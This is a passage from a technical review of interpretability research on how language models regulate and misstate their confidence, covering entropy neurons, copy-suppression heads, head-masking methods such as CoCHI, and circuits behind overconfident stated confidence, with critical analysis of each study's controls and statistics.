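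Other research finds that calibration changes late in the network but does not tie the change to particular neurons. According to *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), Joshi et al. (2025) applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at intermediate layers and found a late correction phase on multiple-choice tests. Components that rescale the output would be expected to act in these late layers, but the correction could also come from the model evaluating its answer there.

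### Attention heads that affect entropy neurons

Attention heads can change confidence through the same normalization. Removing any head changes the length of the stream vector, which rescales all the logits, whatever information the head carried. A common shortcut estimates a head's direct effect on the logits while holding the final divisor fixed. Baroni and colleagues found that the shortcut's average error in GPT-2 Small was 49% of the average size of the true effect. The error was zero in the version with constant divisors.

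Some heads also control entropy neurons through later layers. Stolfo and colleagues traced this for induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "Mr. Smith" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Mr.", an induction head attends to "Smith" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. They gave the model 100 tokens of web text followed by the same 100 tokens, so the second half of each input was predictable from the first.

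GPT-2 Small's entropy dropped sharply in the repeated second half, as expected, but the activations of several entropy neurons also changed. When the researchers held the strongest neuron's activation down to its average from the first half, entropy dropped by up to another 70%. The neuron had been partly offsetting the confidence that came from recognizing the repetition. In natural text containing repeated six-token phrases, the reduction was up to 20%.

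They then switched off induction heads by making them attend only to the first token of the text, as these heads usually do when they have nothing to copy. Switching off the most important one lowered the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Switching off two more as well brought it close to its level on unrepeated text. Switching off non-induction heads from the same layers had little effect.

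In a further ablation, the researchers replaced the main induction head's output with its average over the second halves of many inputs, instead of switching the head off. This average keeps whatever is common to repeated text but contains nothing about the particular token the head would copy. The neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8, so most of the head's influence on it came from a general signal that the text was repeating.

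Repetition is a cue like the rare names that activated the imagined head in the previous section. It may predict when copying will make the model overconfident, but the signal is nearly the same whether the copied token is right or wrong. The circuit behind this signal is only partly known. Adding the average signal to unrepeated text did not activate the neuron much, so other components must contribute. For most of the entropy neurons, the signal seems to pass through later MLP layers and another attention head.

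Removing an induction head would weaken both the copying that lowers entropy and the neuron that raises it, so the net effect on the model's overall confidence is hard to predict. Stolfo and colleagues measured the neuron's activation but not this net effect.

Newer models show a similar link between entropy neurons and copying. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) gave models false statements, each repeated without its ending, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5 completed this with "English", but wrote "Japanese" after the researchers set 12 entropy neurons to their average activations.

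Few answers changed in this way. Phi-1.5 switched to the prompt's answer on 2.5% of the prompts where it had originally given neither that answer nor the one it learned in training, compared with 0.3% when the researchers ablated random sets of neurons of the same size. The larger Llama-3-8B switched on 6.2% of such prompts. In three of the five models, the overall effect on answers was larger than in about 99% of the random ablations, but the results for Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B were less clear.

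Pure rescaling could not have changed any of these answers, because the models always chose the most likely token. The neurons must also have directly affected particular logits. An unchanged top answer is therefore a useful sign of rescaling, but real entropy neurons only approximate it.

### A head that suppresses copying

Attention heads can also raise entropy by acting on particular tokens. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) analysed head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7) of GPT-2 Small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends to the "love" earlier in the prompt and lowers its logit, which makes the correct continuation, "war", more likely.

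To check how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the researchers removed everything the head did except lowering the logits of words that were already in the text and that earlier layers strongly predicted. What remained accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions across a large sample of web text.

They also measured each head's direct effect on entropy by subtracting its output before the final logits. Most heads lowered the entropy, as one would expect from components that help to narrow down the next token. L10H7 raised it more than any other head. To measure overconfidence, they compared the model's calibration curve, which plots accuracy against confidence, with that of a model that is always certain. On this scale 0 means perfect calibration and 1 means complete overconfidence. L10H7 lowered the score, and most other heads raised it. (The paper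 also says that removing the head makes the model underconfident, which contradicts its own plot and is probably a mistake.)

These measurements alone are consistent with L10H7 monitoring the model's confidence and correcting it. McDougall and colleagues consider this possibility. Extreme confidence lowers a model's loss only slightly when it is right and raises it greatly when it is wrong, so training might produce heads that reduce confidence. But they also suggest that the effect on calibration is incidental. A word that has appeared once in a text is more likely to appear again, so early heads may learn to copy words too readily, and L10H7 may have formed to correct them. In that case, they argue, "copy-suppression head" would be a better name than "calibration head".

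The mechanism favours the view that the head only controls output entropy. L10H7 finds its target by attending to an earlier occurrence of the predicted word, so it has no comparable way to suppress a confident mistake about a word that hasn't appeared yet. A general monitor of reliability should respond to confident mistakes whether or not the word has already appeared. There is much better evidence for what the head does than for why it formed, and the paper presents its explanations for that as speculative. One proposed test is to check whether such heads appear at the same time during training as the heads that copy.

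L10H7 also shows why ablating one head can understate its role. Another head in the next layer, L11H10, suppresses copying too. If L10H7 no longer lowers the logit for "love", L11H10 receives a stronger prediction of that word and suppresses it more. The researchers found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker versions in the Pythia models.

### What activates the regulator

All these mechanisms can change confidence without any estimate of reliability, but they may sometimes use one. For example, an estimate computed in earlier layers could determine how active an entropy neuron is.

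Xie and colleagues built a system of roughly this kind. They trained a small network that reads the model's last hidden state and sets a separate temperature for each token. Its training rewarded a flat distribution wherever the model's most likely token was wrong. On MMLU, this reduced the ECE of Llama-2-7b-Chat to 0.125, compared with 0.270 for a single temperature. The last step still divides all the logits by one number, so anyone who examined only that step would see ordinary temperature scaling and miss the trained network that chose the number.

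It is less clear whether this network estimates if an answer is right. It may have learned mainly to apply higher temperatures to the letters that mark multiple-choice answers, which would correct the weakness of the single temperature without distinguishing one answer from another. The adjusted confidence had a Brier score of 0.227. Reporting the model's overall accuracy of 47.4% as the confidence in every answer would have given 0.249, so the adjusted confidence contained some information about individual answers, but this could have come from the original logits. AUROC would have helped to separate these possibilities, but Xie and colleagues do not report it.

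An entropy neuron could in principle do the same inside the model. Much like a linear probe, it applies a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the residual stream. With suitable weights, it would detect likely errors and flatten the output distribution in response.

Training also favors such a connection. In the three-logit example, flattening raises the loss by 0.21 when the first token is right and lowers it by 0.59 when the third is right. If one of these two is always right, flattening reduces the average loss only when the first is wrong more than about 26% of the time. A neuron active mainly in those situations would reduce the loss more than one active everywhere. Cues such as repetition could provide some of this benefit, and an estimate of the model's own reliability might provide more.

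Kumaran and colleagues describe the work on entropy neurons as evidence about calibration at the output, not about how a model computes a representation of confidence while answering. Stolfo and colleagues left question answering to future research. The experiment on repeated text identified one input to these neurons in one small model, and the neurons may respond to other signals when a model answers a factual question. A direct test would measure the model's entropy with the neurons ablated, then compare their normal activations on right and wrong answers with the same ablated entropy. If the activations differed, the neurons would be receiving information about correctness that the rest of the output distribution did not show.

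## Removing attention heads and measuring answer probabilities

Researchers studying entropy neurons first work out what a component does, then test whether it responds to likely errors. In question-answering experiments, they usually start by removing attention heads, then measure how the model's answer probabilities change and infer what the heads were doing. This inference depends on how they choose the heads and what they compare the removal with.

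### Sorting heads with learned gates

Causal head gating, described earlier, gives each head two gate values, one fitted with slight pressure towards 1 ($G^+$) and one with slight pressure towards 0 ($G^-$). Nam and colleagues combine them into three scores:

$$\text{facilitating} = G^-, \qquad \text{interfering} = 1 - G^+, \qquad \text{irrelevant} = G^+ (1 - G^-)$$

A head with gates of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.1 for facilitation, 0.1 for interference and 0.81 for irrelevance, so it counts as irrelevant. If these labels are right, removing a facilitating head should make the model worse at the task, removing an interfering head should make it better, and removing an irrelevant head should make no difference.

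Fitting the gates raises the probability of a target answer, so a head's role depends on the target. An interfering head lowers the probability of being right if the target is the correct answer. If the target is instead the model's own answer, a facilitating head helps the model give that answer but may have nothing to do with how sure the model is.

### Building a mask from confident errors

Ren and colleagues' method, CoCHI, uses the second kind of target. They argue that overconfidence comes from particular network components, which temperature scaling does not change. They tested three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) on five multiple-choice tests: MMLU, two medical exams (MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE) and two science tests (OpenBookQA and SciQ). Every question had four options, and the prompt asked for a single letter.

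They first sorted each model's answers into four classes, according to whether the answer was right and whether the chosen option had a probability of at least 0.5. They then took up to ten questions per class from each test and fitted the gates separately for each class. They counted a head as facilitating if both of its gates were at least 0.5.

They then combined the heads that facilitated confident errors with those that did not facilitate confident right answers, ranked this set by the larger of each head's two gates, and set the top few heads to zero. The method needed no answer key once the mask was complete.

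Ren and colleagues describe six to eight masked heads as a good compromise in the main text, but according to the appendix, the final masks contained ten heads for Llama and eight for each of the other models. The published Llama mask is 40 bytes, which would fit ten four-byte numbers. They tried every size from 1 to 20 and kept the one with the lowest ECE among those that lowered accuracy by no more than 1%. They do not state which questions they used for this search.

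The procedure does not single out heads specific to errors, because a head that is necessary for both confident errors and confident right answers still enters the combined set. Heads that facilitate the errors but not the right answers would be more natural candidates, but the paper does not test that narrower set. The ranking also puts heads that Nam and colleagues would call interfering at the bottom of the list, because both gates of such a head are close to 0. The heads near the top are a mixture of ones the model needs and ones it can do without.

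### CoCHI and temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, which only controls output entropy, is the most useful comparison. The table gives the average ECE on two of the tests, with the published spread between runs. Each model probably had three runs per test, since Ren and colleagues mention 15 runs per model over five tests.

| Model and test | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CoCHI | Brier margin, temperature scaling | Brier margin, CoCHI |
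|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 0.057 ± 0.004 | 0.049 ± 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.063 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedMCQA | 0.056 ± 0.012 | 0.037 ± 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.033 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 0.090 ± 0.018 | 0.085 ± 0.002 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| Mistral-7B, MedMCQA | 0.060 ± 0.031 | 0.038 ± 0.004 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | 0.066 ± 0.017 | 0.060 ± 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.055 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MedMCQA | 0.056 ± 0.026 | 0.038 ± 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.035 |

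CoCHI has the lower average in all six rows, but in five of them the difference is smaller than the larger of the two spreads. It also did better on SciQ for all three models, but only by 0.002 to 0.003. The consistent direction suggests a small but real advantage.

The lead on MMLU also depends on the threshold Ren and colleagues used to separate high from low confidence. They repeated the Llama experiment with five other thresholds, and the ECE ranged from 0.056 to 0.071. Only one of these thresholds, 0.2, gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling. The most likely of four options always has a probability of at least 0.25, so at this threshold every answer counts as confident and the two low-confidence classes are empty. The method then separates answers only by whether they were right, yet its ECE of 0.056 ± 0.010 is within the spread of the main result. Dividing the answers by confidence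 may therefore have contributed very little.

The comparison may also have put temperature scaling at a disadvantage. Ren and colleagues gave every method 40 calibration questions in their timing test. If the main comparison used the same balanced samples, temperature scaling was fitted to a set in which half the answers were wrong, although Llama gets 60% of MMLU right. Adaptive temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.327 for Llama on MMLU, far worse than a single temperature. Xie and colleagues, who developed the adaptive method, had found that it did better than a single temperature on an older Llama model, so the learned methods in this comparison probably had too little data.

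The paper does not report AUROC, so it does not show directly whether CoCHI improves discrimination, but its Brier scores give an indirect indication. The last two columns of the table subtract each method's Brier score from $p(1-p)$, the score for always reporting the overall accuracy *p*. This comparison assumes that the published scores use the confidence in the chosen option. The difference grows when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and shrinks with any remaining miscalibration.

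In four of the six rows, the two margins differ by less than 0.003, so CoCHI separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as temperature scaling. The margin is clearly larger for Mistral on MedMCQA and for Llama on MMLU. Better calibration could account for some of the Mistral difference, but the Llama difference is harder to explain that way and may reflect better discrimination. This is uncertain because CoCHI also changes some of the answers. The published spread in Llama's MMLU accuracy is also large (0.612 ± 0.063), though this may be a misprint, since the Brier score varied by only 0.001.

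### What the masked heads contribute

When Ren and colleagues masked all the heads that facilitate confident errors and no others, Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell from about 0.60 to 0.20, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing, and its ECE rose to 0.47. They interpret these heads as pathways that amplify wrong answers, but the drop in accuracy suggests a more general function. A head that processes the question or produces a letter in the right format would be necessary for right answers as well as confident wrong ones. They also conclude that removing too many heads disrupts essential functions.

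Ren and colleagues also masked random sets of heads, which cut accuracy to 0.21. They call these sets size-matched but don't give the size. A drop that large would be surprising if the sets contained only ten of Llama's 1,024 heads, because Singha Roy, Jhaveri and Triantafyllopoulos (2025), in *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs*, removed 30 random heads from the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and got only 12 incoherent replies in a test with 400 samples. The random sets in the CoCHI experiment were therefore probably as large as one of the broad masks. If so, the result shows only that removing many heads breaks the model, whichever heads they are, and the final mask has no random control. A suitable control would remove many random sets of ten heads, one set at a time, and search for the best ECE among them, as the CoCHI search did.

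One result does not look like uniform flattening. When Ren and colleagues compared the classes separately, calibration improved for confident wrong answers, but it improved more for right answers with low confidence, whose expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU fell by 0.10. When every answer in a group is right, ECE is 1 minus the average confidence. The model therefore became about ten percentage points more confident in these answers, provided it did not change them, whereas raising the temperature would have made it less confident.

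This could be a sign of better self-assessment, but there are simpler explanations. If the original model's confidence determined the classes, some answers fell into the low group partly by chance, and almost any disturbance would tend to raise the model's confidence in them and lower its confidence in answers from the high group. Confidence in the low-confidence wrong answers should then rise too, but the paper gives no figure for them.

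Another possibility is that a masked head favoured a particular letter. Suppose a head adds 1.5 to the logit for "A" on every question. On a question where the model has no information about the answer and the other logits are all 0, it answers "A" with a probability of 0.60. On another question, the model's information favours the correct answer, "B", which has a logit of 1.8, but the extra weight on "A" holds the probability of "B" down to 0.48. Removing the head lowers the first probability to 0.25 and raises the second to 0.67. Discrimination also improves, because confident errors become less confident and hesitant right answers become more confident, even though the head carried no information about the question.

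Mean ablation could test this explanation, because it would preserve the constant preference for "A". If the benefit disappeared, it had come from removing the constant part of the output. Ren and colleagues used only zero ablation in their final mask. They also did not measure stated confidence or give the model an option not to answer, so their results cannot show whether the model's assessment of its answers changed or only the answer probabilities did.

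### Ranking heads by their effect on entropy

CoCHI starts from right and wrong answers, while another approach ignores correctness and ranks heads by how much removing them changes the model's uncertainty. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) uses such a ranking in a system that explains why a model is unsure about a claim. The model reads a claim with two pieces of evidence and decides whether they support it, refute it or do neither. Its uncertainty is the entropy of its probabilities for these three verdicts.

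Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, includes the fact-checking study and describes the selection procedure. Sun set one head at a time to zero on 300 examples, ranked the heads by the absolute change in this entropy, and kept the top 100.

The absolute value discards the direction of the change, so a head whose removal makes the model more certain can rank next to one whose removal makes it less certain. McDougall and colleagues kept the direction in GPT-2 Small and found two more heads, L11H10 and L8H10, that raise entropy as L10H7 does. A ranking by absolute value would have mixed these heads with the majority, which lower entropy. Entropy also doesn't depend on which verdict is most probable. If removing a head swapped probabilities of 0.6 for "supports" and 0.1 for "refutes", the verdict would reverse but the entropy would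 stay the same, and the head would score zero.

These omissions matter less for Sun and colleagues' purpose, which was to use the 100 heads to steer the model's explanations rather than to change its confidence. While the model wrote its explanation, they reduced these heads' attention to everything except the passages that agreed or conflicted most, multiplying the other attention weights by 0.01 before rescaling. To test the explanations, they inserted random words into the input and checked whether the explanations mentioned the words that had most affected the entropy. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on one dataset, the correlation was −0.080 for an ordinary prompt, 0.089 when the prompt named the important passages, and 0.102 when they also steered the heads, so most of the improvement came from the prompt. The ranking identifies heads that influence the entropy of a verdict, which many heads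 could do simply by attending to the evidence.

### Heads that make a model abandon its answer

Singha Roy and colleagues recorded the direction of the effect, but measured the model's replies instead of its probabilities. They placed a sentence containing an answer inside a long, unrelated text and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a question about it. After the model answered correctly, they asked whether it was sure, allowing only "yes" or "no". They counted a "no" as abandoning a correct answer.

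They first tested retrieval heads, which copy information from a long text. Removing the top 30 reduced the share of "yes" replies about as much as removing 30 random heads, so retrieval heads did not seem to keep the model committed to its answer. They then looked for heads that attended strongly to the word "yes" or "no" when the model wrongly replied "no". Masking the top five raised the share of "yes" replies from 67.5% to 82.5%. The share was 78.0% with ten heads masked, 72.8% with fifteen, and 54.0% with twenty.

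Removing five heads produced 60 more "yes" replies out of 400, a substantial gain, but those 400 samples used only five different answer sentences placed in varied contexts. Singha Roy and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing heads and did not test random sets alongside the successful masks. The earlier random removals lowered the share of "yes" replies, which makes a chance gain of this size less likely.

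The role of the five heads is less clear. If they simply favour "no", removing them would produce the same gain without changing any assessment of the answer. To rule this out, the researchers put wrong answers into the conversation, so that "no" became the correct reply. The model replied "no" every time, both with and without the mask.

This control is weaker than it looks because the result was already at its maximum. Suppose the mask raises the logit for "yes" by 1 relative to "no" on every question. The reply switches to "yes" if "no" led by 0.5, but not if "no" led by 6. If the hand-written errors were obvious, "no" could have led by a wide margin on all of them. Measuring the probabilities of "yes" and "no" would have shown a shift even if none of the replies changed.

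The tests on other datasets favour a general shift. Singha Roy and colleagues had the model answer questions from five datasets and then asked it whether its answers were correct. On the easier datasets, masking the heads produced more "yes" replies after correct answers, but also slightly more after wrong ones. On the hardest, MathQA, "yes" became less common after correct answers. The researchers ask whether the mask makes the model overconfident. The increase on the easier datasets was larger after correct answers, so the effect may also depend partly on the answer. However, a uniform change in the "yes" and "no" logits could still produce unequal increases if more of the correct answers had been close to the boundary between the two replies.

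Attention to "yes" or "no" is also only indirect evidence of what a head contributes. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) found an example in a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in the first layer it examined had similarly narrow attention, but the selective attention of one did not matter for the prediction.

### Backup heads and unusual activations

Removing a head measures what the model loses after the rest of the network adjusts. In GPT-2 Small, as described earlier, L11H10 suppresses copying more strongly when L10H7 stops doing so. If either of two heads can do the same job well enough alone, removing one has almost no effect, so a ranking built by removing one head at a time, like Sun's, places both near the bottom.

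Nam and colleagues fit all the gates together, which can find such pairs. But when the gates are pushed towards 0, keeping one head of a pair is enough, and small differences between runs may decide which one is kept. This may partly explain why so few heads had the same role in all ten of their runs. Such instability would be a particular concern for CoCHI, which uses a handful of questions to choose a permanent list of heads. Ren and colleagues do not report how much the list changes between samples, or whether a mask fitted on one test works on another.

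Large edits can also push activations outside the range that later layers normally receive, so the output may change because the network is malfunctioning. Comparing the edit with a random one of the same size is a good check. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered small models between languages by adding a direction to the residual stream. In layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, the chosen direction made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random directions of the same length, so the change was specific to the direction. In the late layers of Llama-3.2-1B, however, random directions also caused some drift between languages, so the same result would be less convincing there.

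A model can score well and still malfunction. When Srivastav steered Qwen's last layer, almost all the output was Chinese, but the text tended to become repetitive. Expected calibration error (ECE) has the same weakness, because a damaged model that guesses among four options and gives each a probability of 0.25 has an ECE close to zero. Ren and colleagues guard against this by limiting the loss in accuracy, but a disturbance that only flattens the probabilities would still stay within that limit.

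Choosing heads with correctness labels also makes the results harder to interpret. When a search picks the mask that brings confidence closest to accuracy, the labels can supply the right average level of confidence, as they do when engineers fit a temperature. Better calibration on new questions then shows that this level carries over, but not that the chosen heads had held any estimate of the model's reliability, mistaken or otherwise.

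### Decoding correctness and changing answers

A more direct way to use correctness labels is to find heads whose activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones, then steer those activations. Inference-time intervention (2023) trains a probe on each head, selects the heads with the most accurate probes, and shifts their activations along the directions the probes learned. If the model uses information about correctness from these heads, the shift should change its answers predictably.

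*COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) tested this method with three models on three sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose in only one of the nine combinations, from 66.8% to 73.8% for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. It fell in the other eight. On the harder MATH-500, Llama dropped from 42.4% to 23.6% and Qwen3-4B from 55.2% to 30.6%. Ren and colleagues also tested the method as a comparison and found that it often reduced accuracy in Llama and Mistral, though not in Gemma.

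The alternative that Dutta and colleagues propose selects heads by their effect on the output. For each head, they compute the difference between its average activation on problems the model goes on to solve and its average on problems it gets wrong. They take these activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. They then calculate how a shift along this direction would change the logits for the first token of the reply, and score the head by how far it favours tokens that usually begin correct replies:

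$$s = \langle W_U^{\top} (p_+ - p_-), \; W_O \, \sigma \theta \rangle$$

Here $\theta$ is the head's correctness direction, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the head's activations along that direction. $W_O$ and $W_U$ are the output and unembedding matrices, and $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the distributions of first tokens in correct and incorrect replies. Steering the eight highest-scoring heads in a band of late layers raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K to 83.7%.

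The controls are better than in the other head experiments. In the run used for this comparison, an unsteered Llama solved 40.8% of MATH-500 problems, and the method raised this to 45.0%. Steering eight random heads from the same layers, each along its own correctness direction, gave 41.1%. Steering the selected heads along random directions of the same length gave 39.7%. Both the choice of heads and the direction therefore mattered. On GSM8K, the method raised accuracy from 65.0% to 82.9%, while reversing the direction lowered it to 46.8%.

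These results show that the selected heads can change whether the model is right, but this effect has little to do with an estimate of correctness. The prompt asks the model to answer without showing its working. Llama's correct replies often begin with "To", as in "To find the total...", while its wrong ones often begin with a dollar sign that opens a formula. Steering makes the model begin with "To" and write a short derivation, which often leads to the right answer. On GSM8K, steering increased the average reply from 93 to 143 tokens.

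Thus, at least in the heads that matter, the direction that separates right from wrong answers is largely one that makes the model start working through the problem. Dutta and colleagues measured accuracy, but the same procedure could mislead in a study of confidence. If it were applied to a field where the model writes "yes" or "no", it would select heads that make one of these words more likely, whether or not those heads carried any estimate of the answer's correctness.

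## Editing heads where the model states its confidence

A model states its confidence by choosing tokens, so researchers can trace that choice to particular components and edit them while keeping the answer fixed. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that raise the number a model reports after a wrong answer, then suppressed them. In the Qwen experiment described earlier, Li and colleagues used a probe to choose which reports to change. Both edits improve calibration, but only the probe-controlled edit clearly improves discrimination, and most of that improvement probably comes from the probe.

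### Finding what raises the reported number

Zhao and colleagues studied two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on MMLU and on two sets of open-ended factual questions, PopQA and NQOpen. Each model answered a question and then, in a separate step, stated its confidence as a number. To measure how strongly the model favoured a high number, the researchers took the logits just before it stated its confidence and subtracted those of low numbers from those of high numbers. Unlike the stated number, this gap varies smoothly, so they could calculate how a small change in any component of the model would affect it.

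They kept only the questions that a model had answered wrongly. For each one, they made a second version of the confidence prompt, replacing the model's answer with the correct one, and compared the gaps for the two versions. Their search used only the pairs in which the replacement lowered the gap by at least a set threshold. They left out pairs in which the gap hardly changed and pairs in which it rose, which they labelled "truth recognition".

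The search scores each connection *e* through which one component's output reaches another:

$$\phi(e) = (x_{\text{own}} - x_{\text{true}}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_e}(\gamma) \, d\gamma$$

Here $x_{\text{own}}$ and $x_{\text{true}}$ are the activations on that connection with the model's own answer and with the correct one, and *L* is the logit gap. The integral averages the gradient over blends of the two activations. Suppose the gap rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. The activation is 2 with the model's own answer and 0 with the correct one. The gradient at 2 is zero, so a score based only on that point would miss the component. The average gradient along the path is 0.5, which gives a score of 1, the true change in the gap.

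The highest-scoring components were mostly in the middle and late layers. In Qwen they were mainly MLP layers, while in Llama an attention head, L14H3 (head 3 in layer 14), ranked first. Removing the circuit's connections eliminated 74 to 79% of the gap, so these components help determine the reported number, whatever they respond to.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the search on the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its top ten components on PopQA were nine MLP layers and one attention head. On NQOpen, all ten were MLP layers, 18 through 27. Ten consecutive layers look more like a whole stretch of the network than a specialized circuit, and late MLP layers may influence almost any token the model writes.

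A comparison in the smaller Qwen model partly answers this objection. The researchers searched the same PopQA records for the components behind the answer. The top ten for the answer and the top ten for stated confidence shared three components, an overlap of 0.18. They conclude that stated confidence is poorly aligned with the computation that retrieves facts. But writing a name and writing a number are different tasks, so their circuits would probably differ somewhat anyway. A search for the components behind some other number, such as a date, would be a closer comparison. The second-order account also predicts a separate circuit, because it requires an evaluation partly independent of the process that chose the answer.

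### What the circuit responds to

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the circuit may impose a default bias towards high confidence. Their search is badly suited to finding such a bias, because it can find only components whose activity changes when the answer changes. If a component raised the gap by the same amount whichever answer was in the prompt, $x_{\text{own}}$ and $x_{\text{true}}$ would be equal and the component would score zero.

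Their most informative control tests which changes matter. They replaced the model's wrong answer with four different things and measured how far the gap fell each time:

| Replacement for the model's own wrong answer | Fall in the logit gap |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 8.50 |
| An alias of the correct answer | 8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | 7.71 |
| An unrelated phrase | 8.68 |

These effects are large. A fall of 8.5 divides the odds of a given high number over a given low one by about 5,000. Replacing the model's answer with the correct one lowered confidence slightly more than replacing it with a plausible wrong answer, and almost as much as replacing it with a phrase that did not answer the question. If the circuit detected correctness, the correct answer should have lowered confidence less than a wrong one, or even raised it. On these records, the circuit responds to the removal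 of the model's own answer and not to the truth of its replacement.

How the records were selected limits how far this result generalizes. The sample included only records where inserting the truth had lowered the model's confidence, so the first row of the table could not have come out otherwise. The other three rows are more informative, but they come from the same questions. The researchers had already set aside the cases where the model seemed to recognize the correct answer, so the control cannot show how often models recognize it.

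A preference for the model's own likely answer would also produce this pattern. A model usually gives its own answer a higher probability than any replacement, so a first-order readout of token probability would drop with all four replacements, including the true one. That readout would still carry some information about correctness, because models tend to be right more often on questions where they give their answer a high probability. A failure to distinguish the truth from other replacements therefore doesn't show that a readout contains no information about correctness.

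The four measured falls are nearly equal, which is evidence about what kind of readout it could be. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.6, the correct answer 0.05 and an unrelated phrase one in a million. If the gap followed the natural logarithm of the probability directly, it would fall by 2.5 for the correct answer and by 13.3 for the phrase. Nearly equal falls fit better with a signal that levels off once an answer becomes unlikely, or with a simple check of whether the answer is the one the model would have given.

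When the model's own answer is left in place, a circuit that carries information about correctness should produce a larger gap on questions the model got right than on those it got wrong. The search used only wrong answers, so it cannot show whether this happens.

A model's confidence in an answer can also depend on who appears to have written it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares the confidence of six open models in their own answers with their confidence in identical answers supplied by a user. The models were up to 26% more confident in their own, a difference that correctness can't explain because the answers were the same. Presenting the models' answers as the user's reduced the models' overconfidence.

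Zhao and colleagues also cite Seo et al. (2026) for the finding that stated confidence is largely independent of the answer. This seems hard to reconcile with their own control, in which changing the answer had a very large effect. The most likely explanation is again selection, because a search limited to records with a large fall will find records where the answer matters.

The excluded records may be more relevant to self-knowledge. In these, the model gave a wrong answer but reported more confidence when the correct answer replaced it. If the wrong answer also had the higher token probability, a first-order readout could not produce this result.

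The same search on these records found a different circuit in the smaller Qwen model. Three of the five leading components the paper names are attention heads (L26H3, L28H4 and L35H3), and none of the circuit's top ten components was in the top ten of the overconfidence circuit. Zhao and colleagues do not analyse this circuit beyond using it to show that the overconfidence circuit is specific.

Selection would complicate that analysis too. A correct answer might raise confidence because it is a more familiar name, or because the model's own answer was oddly worded, and choosing only the pairs where confidence rose would favor such cases. The four replacements would again be a useful test. If the circuit evaluates answers, the correct answer and its alias should raise the gap, but an equally familiar wrong answer should not.

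### Calibration with almost constant confidence

Zhao and colleagues then edited the top ten components together, either by mean ablation or by steering. For steering, they subtracted the average difference between a component's output with the model's own answer and its output with the correct one:

$$\hat{h} = h - \alpha v, \qquad v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h_{\text{own}}^{(i)} - h_{\text{true}}^{(i)} \right)$$

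The strength $\alpha$ ranged up to 1. At a given strength, the edit subtracts the same vector on every question, so it contains no information about which answers are wrong.

Both edits can greatly improve calibration. The best result came from mean ablation in Llama on PopQA, which cut expected calibration error (ECE) by 96.9%, to 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161. The ECE and Brier score are enough to check whether confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones, although Zhao and colleagues do not use AUROC to evaluate their edits.

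If confidence *c* is perfectly calibrated and the model's accuracy is *p*, then

$$\text{Brier} = p(1-p) - \text{Var}(c)$$

A calibrated model can beat the constant score of $p(1-p)$ only if its confidence varies between answers. With an ECE of 0.018, the edited Llama is close enough to calibrated for the equation to be a good approximation, but we still need to find *p*.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested the same Llama model on 500 PopQA questions and measured an accuracy $p$ of 19.2%, with a 95% interval from 16.0 to 22.9%. If $p$ is 19.2%, a model that reported 19.2% confidence in every answer would have a Brier score of $p(1-p) = 0.155$, slightly better than the edited model's 0.161.

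Their prompt was different, so accuracy in the confidence experiment may have differed too. Zhao and colleagues' comparison with temperature scaling gives a second estimate of it. Raising the temperature moves a confidence of 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below it. If a model is right far less than half the time, the best temperature is therefore very high, which puts every confidence near 0.5 and leaves an ECE of about 0.5 − *p*, where *p* is the model's accuracy. Temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.302 for Llama on PopQA, which implies an accuracy of about 19.8% and a constant score of 0.159.

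The two estimates agree well, so mean ablation probably left Llama reporting nearly the same confidence for every question. But at the top of Ruscio and Thompson's interval, $p(1-p)$ is 0.177, which would allow calibrated confidence with a standard deviation of about 0.12.

The same check is possible for other results. Each row of the table uses the edit with the lowest Brier score and, where possible, an accuracy estimate from temperature scaling. MMLU has no accuracy estimate, but $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.25, the Brier score for reporting 50% every time.

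| Model and dataset | Edit | Estimated accuracy | Constant score, $p(1-p)$ | Brier score after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | Mean ablation | 0.198 | 0.159 | 0.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | Steering, $\alpha$ = 0.6 | 0.255 | 0.190 | 0.199 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | Steering, $\alpha$ = 0.6 | 0.196 | 0.158 | 0.159 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | Steering, $\alpha$ = 0.7 | – | at most 0.25 | 0.242 |
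| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | Steering, $\alpha$ = 0.6 | – | at most 0.25 | 0.263 |

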